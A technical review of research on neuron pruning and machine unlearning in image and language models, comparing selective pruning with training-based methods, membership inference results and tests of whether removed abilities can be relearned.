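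*Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* (Dobs, Martinez and colleagues, 2022) examined whether a network trained on two tasks would separate them without any built-in reason to do so. Dobs and colleagues trained image networks to recognise both faces and objects, and used lesion experiments as part of their analysis. The networks split the two tasks into distinct pathways. The early stages did general visual processing and the last stages were dedicated to faces, according to *An optimized solution for face recognition*, an article from MIT News. The split was weaker for other categories, such as food and cars, according to the abstract of a talk on World Wide. Separation therefore seems to depend on the pair of tasks. Selective pruning similarly separated code from prose much better than Python from other code.

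### Mathematics, language and reasoning

Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Math Neurosurgery*, tried to isolate mathematical ability in five language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They removed single weights instead of whole neurons. Their method, MathNeuro, calculates Wanda's product of weight size and input size on school maths problems and again on a non-mathematical task, takes the top few percent of weights in each layer for both, and keeps only the weights that are on the maths list alone:

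T_maths = TopK(maths) \ TopK(other)

Selective pruning ranks neurons by a ratio, whereas this rule excludes any weight important enough to be on both lists. Deleting the full maths list destroyed mathematical ability in every model, but also reading comprehension and general knowledge. Deleting only the weights specific to maths still removed mathematical ability, but reduced the other abilities about as much as random deletions did. In the smallest Llama 3.2 model, the maths-specific weights made up 1.51% or 1.84% of the total, depending on the comparison task.

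Lists made from two samples of 100 or more problems shared about 95% of their weights, so the selection didn't depend much on which problems were sampled. The pruned models also failed at three maths datasets that Christ and colleagues hadn't used for selection, but mostly kept their performance on five other language and reasoning tasks. Christ and colleagues tried eight list sizes and reported the best, which makes the separation between maths and other tasks look somewhat cleaner than it would with a size chosen in advance. The selected weights were spread almost evenly through the model's layers, so an ability can have its own weights without being confined to one region.

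*The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) borrows its method from brain imaging. Neuroscientists find the brain's language areas by comparing activity while people read sentences with activity while they read lists of made-up words. AlKhamissi and colleagues gave both kinds of text to language models and selected the units that best distinguished the two. Ablating these units harmed performance on language tasks more than ablating the same number of other units. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) note in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* that the approach gave mixed results for reasoning.

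Han and colleagues have since produced a much larger map, covering 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They sorted the tasks into language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning, which depend on different networks in the human brain. For each task, they wrote pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and scored each feed-forward neuron by

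Score = (z_original − z_alternative) × gradient

This is a version of activation times gradient that uses the change in activation between the two problems. A neuron that is equally active on both problems scores zero, however strongly it responds to numbers in general. Using the change removes much of the effect of subject matter, which complicates the selectivity score.

They took the top 0.1% of neurons for each task and measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Tasks of the same kind overlapped by 12.9% on average and tasks of different kinds by 3.0%. Random sets of this size would overlap by less than 0.1%, so even arithmetic and social reasoning share many more neurons than chance would predict. Code and arithmetic shared substantially more neurons than tasks of different kinds, which is consistent with Li and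 colleagues' difficulty in removing Python while keeping maths.

Han and colleagues then replaced the activations of one task's top neurons with the values those neurons had on the alternative problem, and tested the model on a different task. The table shows the average drop in accuracy in percentage points.

| Neurons selected for | Loss on tasks of the same kind | Loss on tasks of other kinds |
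|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Setting the neurons to zero or to their average values gave similar results. The separation is clearest for language and weaker for physical and social reasoning, where removing the neurons did about four times as much damage to their own kind of task as to the others.

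Some of the overlap within each kind may come from the wording of the problems. For example, seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template of two worked examples followed by a new case. Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on GPT-2, which can't solve the reasoning problems, and found that its neurons separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. GPT-2 received the same wording, so wording alone doesn't produce the full pattern.

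## Selective pruning compared with other unlearning methods

Selective pruning runs a model on two datasets and deletes neurons, whereas most other unlearning methods train the model further. The simplest of these, fine-tuning, trains the model for a few more rounds on the retain set alone. It relies on catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of networks to lose abilities that new training doesn't involve. The model may forget very little, because nothing in the training directly lowers its performance on the forget set.

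Gradient ascent does push it away. Ordinary training changes the weights θ to reduce the loss, while gradient ascent changes them to increase the loss on the forget set, with a step size η:

θ ← θ + η ∇L_forget(θ)

Gradient ascent trains the model to increase its loss on the data it should forget. This loss has no upper limit, so the process has no natural stopping point and can ruin the rest of the model. A variant called gradient difference adds a second term that keeps the loss on the retain set low.

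Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, timed several unlearning methods on ResNet-18, a small image classifier. Fine-tuning took 6% as long as retraining from scratch, and gradient ascent took 2%. Fisher forgetting, which adds scaled random noise to the weights, took 90%. Pochinkov and Schoots cite a range of 2% to 9% for these methods, including Fisher forgetting, so they seem to have misread 0.9 as 9%. Their main point still holds, since even 2% of the cost of training a large language model is a lot of money.

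Task arithmetic, a 2022 method by Ilharco and colleagues, uses fine-tuning in reverse. To make a model less toxic, one first trains a copy of it on toxic text. The difference between the copy's weights and the original weights is the "task vector", which one then subtracts from the original:

θ_new = θ − (θ_toxic − θ)

The image comparison below includes three more methods. "Amnesiac" unlearning gives the forget set random wrong labels and trains the model on them. The "incompetent teacher" method trains the model to imitate a bad model on the forget set and a good one on everything else. UNSIR damages the model with noise designed to maximise its error on the forget set, then repairs it by training on the retain set.

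### Selective synaptic dampening

The closest relative of selective pruning in this comparison is selective synaptic dampening, which also compares importance on two datasets. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, score individual weights by their Fisher information. For weight θ_i, this is the average squared gradient of the log-probability that the model gives to the data:

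F_i(D) = average over D of (∂ log p / ∂θ_i)²

A large value means that a small change in the weight would change the model's predictions on D considerably. The method leaves a weight alone unless F_i(D_forget) > α F_i(D_train), where D_train is the whole training set. It multiplies each selected weight by

β_i = min( λ F_i(D_train) / F_i(D_forget), 1 )

Foster and colleagues used α = 10 and λ = 1 for ResNet-18 on the CIFAR image datasets. With these settings, a weight 8 times as important on the forget set as on the training set stays the same, while a weight 20 times as important shrinks to 5% of its size.

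They chose to shrink weights because pruning treats a weight just above the threshold the same as one far above it. With their settings, though, the difference from pruning is small. Every selected weight has an importance ratio above α, so β is always below λ/α. When a whole class is removed, β is below 0.1 for ResNet-18 and below 0.2 for the vision transformer, so every selected weight loses at least 80% of its size. For a dataset of celebrity faces, where α was 50 and λ was 0.1, every selected weight loses at least 99.8%.

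Dampening differs from selective pruning mainly in that it works on single weights and needs gradients. When Foster and colleagues removed the "rocket" class from a CIFAR-100 classifier, they changed only 1.7% of the weights. Because the denominator uses the whole training set, one can calculate F_i(D_train) once, store it and discard the training data, then reuse the stored values for every later request. Dampening took two minutes to remove the rocket class from ResNet-18, compared with 30 minutes for retraining and eight hours for Fisher forgetting.

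### Membership inference

A model can have low accuracy on the forget set and still retain information about it. Researchers therefore also use membership inference attacks to predict whether a particular example was in the training data. Models tend to do better on examples they were trained on, so an attacker can train a small classifier to recognise training examples from the model's output probabilities. In the image experiments below, the membership inference score is the percentage of the forget set that this classifier labels as training data.

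The ideal score is the one a retrained model would get, which is usually above zero because the classifier wrongly labels some pictures as training data. A score far below the retrained model's means that the unlearned model treats the forget set unusually, which an attacker could notice. Foster and colleagues give the example of a model that recognises other aircraft but classifies a Boeing as a mushroom. They call this the Streisand effect, because the attempt to hide something draws attention to it.

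The difference is clearest when the forget set is a random sample. Foster and colleagues removed 100 random pictures from a ResNet-18 classifier trained on CIFAR-10. A model retrained without them still classified 94.1% of them correctly, because it had learned the same classes from other pictures. Its membership inference score was 74.2%. Dampening came close to both figures, with 93.6% and 72.7%. Amnesiac unlearning reduced accuracy to 59.0% and the score to 25.2%, which are much too low because the goal is to match the retrained model, not to reach zero.

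In this experiment, the attack can't confirm that dampening removed the pictures' influence, because it barely distinguishes a model trained on them from one trained without them. The original model, which had unlearned nothing, scored 75.8%, less than two points above the retrained one.

Some papers report membership inference the other way round. Jia and colleagues count the forget examples that the attack labels as *not* training data, so higher numbers mean better forgetting, although they too treat the retrained model's value as the target.

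### Removing a class from CIFAR-100

Pochinkov and Schoots compared selective pruning with these methods by removing one class at a time from a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100. The table gives accuracy on the retain and forget sets and the membership inference score (MI), all in percent. The retraining figures come from Foster and colleagues.

| Method | Rocket: retain | Forget | MI | Mushroom: retain | Forget | MI |
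|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 89.8 | 93.9 | 98.6 | 89.8 | 94.7 | 92.8 |
| Retraining | 90.1 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 90.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 85.5 | 60.1 | 1.2 | 85.3 | 70.8 | 0.8 |
| Incompetent teacher | 87.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 87.5 | 44.0 | 0.0 |
| UNSIR | 84.0 | 0.0 | 11.6 | 83.7 | 0.0 | 8.6 |
| Amnesiac | 86.4 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 86.8 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Dampening | 88.9 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 88.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
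| Selective pruning | 89.4 | 0.0 | 3.8 | 89.5 | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Apart from retraining, pruning kept the most accuracy on the other classes in both cases. For rockets, it also had the membership inference score closest to the retrained model's. The gap was 0.6 percentage points, or three of the 500 training pictures CIFAR-100 has per class, which is about as much as the score varied between retraining runs. Pruning did less well on mushrooms. The pruned model still recognised 3% of them, and its membership inference score was about ten pictures above the retrained model's, while dampening's was three or four below.

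The results for the rival methods differ widely between the table and earlier experiments by Foster and colleagues, who tested most of them on the same two classes, also with a vision transformer. Fine-tuning left 0.5% accuracy on rockets in their experiments, compared with 60.1% in the table, and UNSIR left 65.3%, compared with 0%. Dampening had a membership inference score of 3.8% on mushrooms in their paper and 0.0% in the table. With the 3.8% figure, pruning's score would be closer than dampening's to that of retraining. These discrepancies are larger than the differences between pruning and dampening, so the comparison supports calling pruning competitive on these two classes but doesn't establish which method is better.

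### Reducing toxic text

For language models, Pochinkov and Schoots compared pruning with task arithmetic as ways to reduce toxic output. They used online comments rated at least 0.8 for toxicity as the forget set and comments rated at most 0.2 as the retain set. They had each model write 1,000 continuations of a prompt and measured toxicity with Detoxify, an automatic classifier. The prompt for GPT-2 Large was "I don't care if this is controversial". Llama 2 rarely continued that prompt with anything toxic, so they used "I swear, I just don't know if" instead.

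| Model | Toxic outputs (%) | Mean toxicity | Perplexity on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, quoted baseline | 4.8 | 0.06 | 16.4 |
| After subtracting the task vector (quoted) | 0.8 | 0.01 | 16.9 |
| GPT-2 Large, new baseline | 3.5 | 0.08 | 18.0 |
| After selective pruning | 0.3 | 0.02 | 18.5 |
| OPT-1.3B | 1.5 | 0.03 | 16.7 |
| After selective pruning | 0.1 | 0.01 | 17.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.5 | 0.06 | 7.90 |
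| After selective pruning | 0.0 | 0.03 | 7.94 |

Pruning clearly reduced the number of toxic outputs in all three models, but it is harder to say whether it did better than task arithmetic. Pochinkov and Schoots took the task arithmetic results from the paper by Ilharco and colleagues, and the two groups measured different values even for the unmodified GPT-2 Large. Relative to each group's own baseline, pruning cut the share of toxic outputs by a factor of about 12 and task arithmetic by a factor of 6. But the final figures correspond to only three toxic comments out of 1,000 for pruning and eight for task arithmetic, and chance could easily produce a difference of that size. Task arithmetic reduced mean toxicity more, by a factor of 6 compared with 4 for pruning.

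The share of toxic outputs can also be misleading by itself. When further pruning made Llama 2 collapse, it still produced no comments above the toxicity threshold because its text was garbled, but its mean toxicity rose. Mean toxicity could also rise again in OPT if pruning went much further. A single prompt per model is also a narrow test, since a model might avoid toxic continuations of one sentence and still produce them after another.

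Pochinkov and Schoots see a safety advantage in pruning, because it can remove an ability but is unlikely to strengthen one. Reducing toxicity with task arithmetic requires training a more toxic model first, and adding the resulting task vector to the original model, instead of subtracting it, would make that model more toxic too.

### Pruning before another unlearning method

Pruning can also make other unlearning methods work better, even when the weights to prune are chosen without using the forget set. Jia and colleagues removed the 95% of ResNet-18's weights with the smallest absolute values, then applied four unlearning methods to remove one class of CIFAR-10 at a time. One method, influence unlearning, estimates how the weights would have differed without the forget set and changes them accordingly. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over ten trials. A retrained model has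 0% accuracy on the forget set and about 100% on the remaining training data.

| Method | Forget set: full network | Forget set: sparse | Remaining data: full network | Remaining data: sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 77.5 | 26.4 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 6.9 | 1.9 | 92.6 | 87.7 |
| Fisher forgetting | 20.1 | 5.2 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| Influence unlearning | 12.2 | 0.5 | 98.0 | 97.2 |

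All four methods forgot more in the sparse network. Fine-tuning, which had barely worked in the full network, improved the most. But gradient ascent did more damage to the other classes, and sparsity itself lowered accuracy. Retraining the sparse network gave a test accuracy of 91.8%, three points lower than retraining the full one.

Jia and colleagues support the result with a bound on how far gradient ascent can end up from the retrained model after removing one training example:

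error = O( η² t ‖m ⊙ (θ_t − θ_0)‖ σ(m) )

Here t is the number of training steps, θ_t − θ_0 is how far the weights have moved since training began, and m is a mask with a 0 for every pruned weight and a 1 for every remaining weight. The last factor, σ(m), measures how sharply the loss curves in the directions of the remaining weights. For given weights, adding zeros to the mask can't lengthen the masked vector or increase σ(m), so it can't raise the upper limit on the error. But reducing that limit doesn't guarantee a smaller error, and the proof doesn't cover fine-tuning or the removal of a whole class.

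The method used to make the network sparse also matters. Iterative magnitude pruning, which alternates between pruning and training, gives the most accurate sparse networks but didn't help unlearning at all. Jia and colleagues attribute this to its heavy reliance on the training data, which includes the examples to be forgotten.

They also combined the two steps by fine-tuning with a penalty on the total size of the weights, which pushes unimportant weights towards zero:

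minimise L_retain(θ) + γ ‖θ‖₁

The best version reduced γ gradually during training. After unlearning a random tenth of CIFAR-10, its accuracy on the forget set was 94.65%, almost the same as the retrained model's 94.59%. Unlearning took 2.5 minutes, compared with 42 for retraining, but accuracy on new pictures was 91.3%, compared with 94.4% for the retrained model.

### MANU and models that process images and text

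After unlearning, a multimodal model, which accepts pictures as well as text, may no longer give a person's occupation when shown a photograph, but still give it when asked about the person by name. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2025) adapts selective pruning to this problem. Its method, MANU, scores the feed-forward neurons in both the vision and language parts of the model, using questions with and without pictures.

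MANU keeps the ratio of forget importance to retain importance but redefines importance as the sum of four measures. The names resemble those of Pochinkov and Schoots's measures, but three of the four now measure the gap between the two kinds of input. The first, for example, is

I_abs = |Z_multi − Z_text| / (Z_multi + Z_text + ε)

Z_multi is the neuron's mean absolute activation on questions with pictures, and Z_text is the same for questions without them. A neuron with a mean of 2 on both gets a score of zero, while one with means of 0.3 with pictures and 0.1 without gets 0.5. The frequency and root-mean-square measures have the same structure, so all three give a score of zero to a neuron that is equally active with and without a picture, even though it could hold knowledge the model uses for both kinds of question.

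The remaining measure, based on variance, doesn't compare the two kinds of input and can give such a neuron a high score. It also has no upper limit, whereas the other three can't exceed 1. Since MANU adds the four together, the variance measure will dominate the sum in any layer with large activations. Liu and colleagues don't test the measures separately in their main experiments, so it is unclear how much comparing the two kinds of input contributes.

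MANU was tested on MLLMU-Bench, a set of questions about invented people. The models were first trained on these people's profiles, and MANU was then used to try to make the models forget some of the profiles, called the forget set. The table shows LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy, in percent, on multiple-choice questions when the forget set contained a tenth of the profiles. Each figure is the average of the accuracy on questions with pictures and on questions without.

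| Model | Forget set | Retain set | Real celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 49.2 | 46.7 | 51.8 |
| MANU, 2% of neurons pruned | 38.4 | 44.9 | 48.0 |
| MANU, 5% | 37.8 | 41.6 | 45.0 |
| MANU, 10% | 34.8 | 34.2 | 43.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 43.9 | 41.9 | 42.6 |
| Gradient difference | 41.6 | 43.7 | 40.9 |

With 2% of neurons pruned, MANU beat both gradient methods in every column. Pruning 10% lowered accuracy by another 3.6 points on the forget set but by 10.7 points on the retain set, so the additional neurons mattered more to the profiles the model was supposed to keep. When the forget set contained 15% of the profiles, accuracy on the forget set was slightly lower with gradient ascent than with MANU (40.9% against 42.1%), but accuracy on the retain set fell to 40.4%, compared with 46.9% for MANU.

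Newer methods have since been compared with MANU, but its measured effect has varied widely. Liu and colleagues report that it lowered LLaVA's accuracy on the forget set by 10.5 points when that set contained 5% of the profiles. Two later papers tested it on the same benchmark with LLaVA-1.5-7B. Averaging their results for questions with and without pictures gives a drop of 4.5 points in *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) and 1.2 points in *Cross-Modal Unlearning via Influential Neuron Path Editing in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025). Each group trained its own starting model on the profiles, and they may have pruned different shares of the neurons.

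MANU did worse on CLEAR, a similar benchmark with invented authors. In tests by Wang and colleagues, it lowered LLaVA's accuracy on picture questions from 63.3% to 39.8% on the forget set and from 54.0% to 25.8% on the retain set. The drop was larger on the retain set, which MANU was supposed to protect. Both later papers were promoting a rival method, so neither group had much reason to tune MANU carefully, but the results at least show that it doesn't work reliably with default settings.

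### Training only the selected neurons

Newer methods often use neuron selection to decide where to train. SIMU, which Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur (2025) developed for language models, deletes nothing. It gives each feed-forward neuron an attribution score on the forget set, much like the score for knowledge neurons but calculated from gradients of the loss. In each layer, it selects the neurons that score above a chosen fraction of the highest score. It then runs gradient difference with an optimiser that takes the curvature of the loss into account, and it lets the feed-forward weights change only at the selected neurons:

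θ_new = M ⊙ θ_updated + (1 − M) ⊙ θ_old

The mask M is 1 for the weights of selected neurons and 0 for other feed-forward weights. All the attention layers' projection weights can change, so SIMU confines only part of the unlearning to the selected neurons.

The printed attribution formula may have the wrong sign. It multiplies the activation by the gradient of the loss, which gives a positive score to neurons that make the correct answer less likely. Selecting the highest-scoring neurons would then miss those that support the correct answer, unless the program reverses the sign.

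The table compares SIMU with the same training method without a mask. The first two rows show the percentage of answers that match exactly on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. The third shows a similar score for knowledge, converted to a percentage, on LUME, a benchmark that mixes invented stories, fake personal details and real documents.

| Test and model | Forget set: no mask | Forget set: SIMU | Retain set: no mask | Retain set: SIMU |
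|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, Llama 2 7B | 10.3 | 20.0 | 72.3 | 78.0 |
| TOFU, OLMo 1B | 22.8 | 10.3 | 78.0 | 75.5 |
| LUME, Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |

The mask clearly improved the results on LUME, but on TOFU it improved one goal at the expense of the other, and the goal that improved was different for each of the two models. Agarwal and colleagues combine forgetting, retention and membership inference into one overall score. For Llama 2 on TOFU, that score is 0.796 both with and without the mask. The score is also higher when the membership inference result is closer to zero, although the target for removing training data is the retrained model's value.

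Li and colleagues' method, MIP-Editor, prunes neurons first and then trains the model. They argue that scoring neurons one at a time misses how information passes between layers, so they look for paths with one neuron in each layer. Starting at the first layer, the program adds the neuron from each layer that most increases the path's joint attribution score. The score uses gradients for text and squared gradients, as in Fisher information, for pictures. Both versions use only the forget set, so a neuron on the path may be just as important for the retain set.

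To repair that damage, MIP-Editor sets the selected neurons to zero and then trains only those neurons, leaving the rest of the model fixed. One part of the training restores correct answers on the retain set. Another takes the vector h that the model produces at a chosen layer for a forget example and pushes it towards a random direction u:

L_forget = ‖h − v‖², where v = λ ‖h_original‖ u

A third part keeps the vectors for the retain set close to their original values. So this method reuses the pruned neurons rather than leaving them inactive. They help partly to recover lost knowledge and partly to scramble the model's response to the forget set.

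With 5% of the MLLMU-Bench profiles in the forget set, MIP-Editor lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on picture questions about them from 39.2% to 4.8%. These are multiple-choice questions, so guessing would normally score far higher than 4.8%. A model that had never seen the profiles would presumably guess, so this may be another case of the Streisand effect. Accuracy on the retain set rose from 37.7% to 58.2%, which must be due to the extra training and not the pruning. On LLaVA, accuracy on picture questions about the forget set fell less, from 56.8% to 38.4%, and accuracy on the retain set fell from 51.6% to 47.2%.

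Wang and colleagues have a narrower goal. They want the model to stop recognising a person's face but still answer written questions about that person by name. They use Pochinkov and Schoots's ratio with mean absolute activation, but put three kinds of data in the denominator:

Score = I(forget, pictures) / ( I(forget, text) + I(retain, pictures) + I(retain, text) )

The written questions about the forgotten person therefore count as data to protect. The program prunes every neuron that scores above a threshold in the feed-forward layers of the vision part, then trains that part while leaving the language model fixed. A mask based on a ratio of squared gradients limits which weights the forgetting step can change. Training also uses distillation, which pushes the model's internal vectors for pictures of other people to stay close to those of the original model.

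On MLLMU-Bench, this lowered LLaVA's accuracy on pictures of the forgotten people from 45.8% to 29.8%, while accuracy on written questions about them fell only from 38.4% to 35.8%. Accuracy on pictures of other people hardly changed, going from 45.2% to 45.0%. MMUnlearner, an earlier method that uses a similar mask but doesn't prune, did almost as well, with 31.2% on pictures of the forgotten people and 44.2% on pictures of other people.

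Much of the selectivity came from the later training steps. Training the vision part without the mask or distillation reduced accuracy on the forgotten people's pictures to 15.8%, but also reduced accuracy on other people's pictures to 20.5%. The mask raised accuracy on other people's pictures to 39.1%, and adding distillation raised it to 45.0%. Wang and colleagues report that pruning followed by masked training worked better than either alone, so pruning seems to help, but the choice of neurons can't explain the final scores by itself.

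## Whether a pruned ability is gone

There are three possibilities when a pruned model fails at code, and each needs its own test. The model may still have much of what it learned about programming and only have stopped showing the ability. It may have lost so much that relearning to code takes about as long as learning it for the first time. The strictest possibility is that training on code has left no trace in the weights.

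| Outcome | Test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The model no longer shows the ability | Performance on the forget set, with varied prompts and formats | Nobody can try every prompt |
| The ability is costly to relearn | Relearning test: brief further training, then the same measurement | The training may teach the ability afresh |
| The training data has left no trace | Comparison with a model retrained without the data | Retraining a large language model costs too much |

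For language models, Pochinkov and Schoots tested only whether the ability still showed after pruning. They hypothesise that pruning is more likely to eradicate a behaviour than to hide it, but checking this would require a relearning test, which they didn't run because retraining large models is costly. For such a test, they suggest the anamnesis index, which measures how much further training a model needs to regain its original performance on the forget set. They also leave open whether pruning removes knowledge of programming or only the ability to handle text laid out like code.

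Pruning may be less likely than other unlearning methods to hide knowledge instead of removing it. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes how unlearning by further training can create "spurious unlearning neurons", which suppress knowledge that the model still has. Pruning can't train neurons to do this because it only sets weights to zero. But it can still cut off access to knowledge without removing it. If a deleted neuron helped the model recognise that a text was code, later neurons that predict Python syntax might remain intact but unused.

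Low accuracy doesn't show whether a model has lost information or only stopped using it in its output. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) finds that some leading unlearning methods for image classifiers mostly change the last layer. The classifier no longer gives the forgotten label, but its internal representations remain very similar to the original ones.

### Relearning place names

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, retrained models after pruning the neurons associated with a concept. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2, all small by current standards, to label the names of people, places and organisations. They then ranked the neurons by how much their average activation differed between place names and other words, and set the weights of the top half to zero. They retrained the pruned models on the same task for up to eight epochs,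 or passes through the training data.

The table shows F1 scores for all types of name. F1 combines the share of names the model finds with the share of its labels that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

| Model and neurons pruned | Intact | Pruned | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place-name neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
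| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

After pruning, DistilBERT lost nearly all of its ability, then regained most of it within two epochs of retraining. But the intact model had needed only three epochs of fine-tuning to learn the task, and the retraining used the full set of labelled examples, so the pruned model could have learned the task again from scratch. The experiment shows that half the neurons are enough to relearn the task, but not that the ability survived pruning.

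The DistilGPT2 results are harder to interpret because deleting random neurons did more damage than deleting the place-name neurons. Either the ranking missed the neurons this model needed for the task, or many of the neurons it selected were unnecessary.

Lo and colleagues report that the concept reappeared in earlier layers. In DistilBERT, the last layer's share of the neurons most responsive to place names fell from 22% to 9%, while layer 4's share rose from 14% to 20%. In GPT-2, the responsive neurons became more evenly spread. Part of the shift may come from the method, since pruning removed the most responsive neurons and the new ranking includes only the remaining ones.

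For DistilGPT2, the paper's table shows the last layer's share falling from 26% to 8%. But in the random-pruning experiment, the last layer of the same intact model has a share of only 7%. The table's two columns may therefore be swapped, which would mean the concept moved towards the last layer.

One neuron in layer 5 of DistilBERT originally responded most to words such as "1970", "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two epochs of retraining, its top words included "Palestinian", "Venezuelan" and "Damascus". After eight, they included "Maltese" and "Malaysian", but also "Bronze" and "Egyptian" again. Lo and colleagues suggest that neurons which already respond to related words are "primed" to take over a pruned concept, although they say the relationship is unclear.

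Siam and colleagues also found that fine-tuning substantially restored the performance of their pruned maths and coding models, especially the heavily pruned ones. But they mainly removed the neurons least specific to the task, so their result is weak evidence of how well a model recovers after losing the most specific ones.

### Neuron ablation in the MUDMAN project

In *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared many unlearning methods by applying each one, giving the model a fixed amount of further training on the forget set, and measuring its performance. As a baseline, they gave the same training to a model that had unlearned nothing. In one task, they tried to remove Python from three models with 14 million to about 1 billion parameters while protecting performance on Wikipedia text. They stripped the comments from the Python code so that the models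 wouldn't unlearn English too.

Almost all the methods made the models worse on the forget set, but relearning typically restored performance immediately. One failed method ablated the feed-forward neurons that were most active on the forget task and least active on the retain task, which is close to selective pruning. Sondej and colleagues found that ablating single weights worked "dramatically better", scoring each weight by multiplying the activation before it by the activation after it. They concluded that whole neurons are too coarse a unit. But *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, a progress report by the same group, lists both kinds of ablation among the methods that were not robust.

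This is the most direct evidence against the idea that pruning eradicates an ability, but it comes from conditions unfavourable to pruning. Sondej and colleagues tested the failed methods on the 14-million-parameter version of Pythia and give no figures for neuron ablation. Pythia was the least separable model family in Pochinkov and Schoots's experiments, and selective pruning looked almost random even in models about nine times as large as this one. The MUDMAN searches also rejected any run that raised the loss on the retain set by more than 0.05, which is about a 5% rise in perplexity, whereas Pochinkov and Schoots allowed general perplexity to double when they reported a 64-fold increase on code. Neuron ablation might hold up better in a larger, more separable model, but nobody in this project tested that.

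Interventions worked best on the first feed-forward matrix, W_in, or on the gating matrix in gated models. Sondej and colleagues think this is because changing these weights can switch neurons off, and further training can't update a neuron that is always inactive. Pruned neurons are also inactive, but a model can still relearn the ability through its other neurons, as DistilBERT seems to have done with place names.

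### Paris, Rome and disruption masking

A model trained to stop completing "The capital of France is" with "Paris" could forget the fact, but it could also forget what "capital" means or that a noun often follows "is". The MUDMAN group found that unlearning "Paris" as the capital of France also weakened "Rome" as the capital of Italy, about 75% as strongly. The effect was somewhat stronger for countries closer to France, with some exceptions, and very weak in languages with other alphabets. The group suspects that the model was mostly losing its understanding of the English word "capital" in that context.

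This kind of damage is easy to reverse. If the model still links France to Paris but no longer handles the word "capital", a few examples about other countries could bring back the answer "Paris". Pruning could have the same problem. A neuron that tracks indentation may score as highly specific to code, and deleting it would make the model worse at predicting Python without removing any knowledge of algorithms.

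*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) describes a similar recovery. Fine-tuning a network on unrelated concepts brought back an erased one, and the new weight changes largely reversed those that had erased it. Fine-tuning can't restore pruned neurons in this way, so a pruned model could regain an ability only by some other means.

Sondej and colleagues try to avoid the unnecessary damage through disruption masking. For each weight i, they calculate u_i, the gradient of the loss used for unlearning, and r_i, the gradient of the loss on the retain set. They change the weight only if the two have the same sign:

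g_i = u_i if u_i and r_i have the same sign, and 0 otherwise

The weight then moves by −αg_i, where α is the step size. For a small step, the loss on the retain set changes by approximately

ΔL_retain ≈ −α Σ g_i r_i

Every nonzero product g_i r_i is positive, so the step should reduce the retain loss. Suppose lowering one weight worsens Python predictions but improves English ones, while lowering another worsens both. Disruption masking would lower only the first weight.

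Sondej and colleagues use a running average of the retain gradients, because a single batch of text poorly predicts what will harm the model in general. About half the weights pass the test at any time. Like selective pruning, the method compares a forget set with a retain set, but it selects individual weights, adjusts them slightly, and selects again at the next step.

MUDMAN combines disruption masking with two other techniques. It keeps the unlearning steps the same size, and it computes the unlearning gradients on a copy of the model that has relearned the forget set, in case parts of the ability have become dormant in the main model. It did 40% better than TAR, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, although Sondej and colleagues simplified TAR to match their set-up. Most of the improvement came from disruption masking.

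The progress report doesn't claim to have shown that the abilities are gone. Its writers tested for remaining abilities only by fine-tuning, and in the discussion below the report, one of them calls the drop in accuracy on a biology test "underwhelming". The project does support the idea that careful selection helps. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), which builds on selective pruning's comparison of forget and retain importance, likewise reports that resistance to relearning depends on which weights move, not on how far they move overall.

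### Tests that teach the answer

A relearning test can also make unlearning look worse than it is, because a model that performs well after further training may have learned the answers from that training rather than recovered hidden knowledge. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, looked for this problem in TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. They used Phi-1.5, a language model released before TOFU, so it couldn't have known anything about these authors. Training it on multiple-choice questions about some of them significantly improved its accuracy on questions about the others. The questions must contain patterns that help with guessing, and someone running a relearning test could mistake the improvement for recovered knowledge.

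Prompts can add information too. Earlier researchers had found a 100-token prompt that raised an unlearned model's accuracy on a test of hazardous biology to nearly 55%. Each token is one of about 32,000, so the prompt can carry 100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits. The test has roughly 1,300 questions with four options each, so it takes 2 bits to specify an answer. Feng and colleagues estimate that specifying 55% of the answers would take 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits. The comparison is rough, because some answers would be right by chance and an optimised prompt is unlikely to use its full capacity. But Feng and colleagues also showed that a prompt optimised on a model overfitted to the test could raise the accuracy of an ordinary model that had unlearned nothing from 39.9% to 53.8%.

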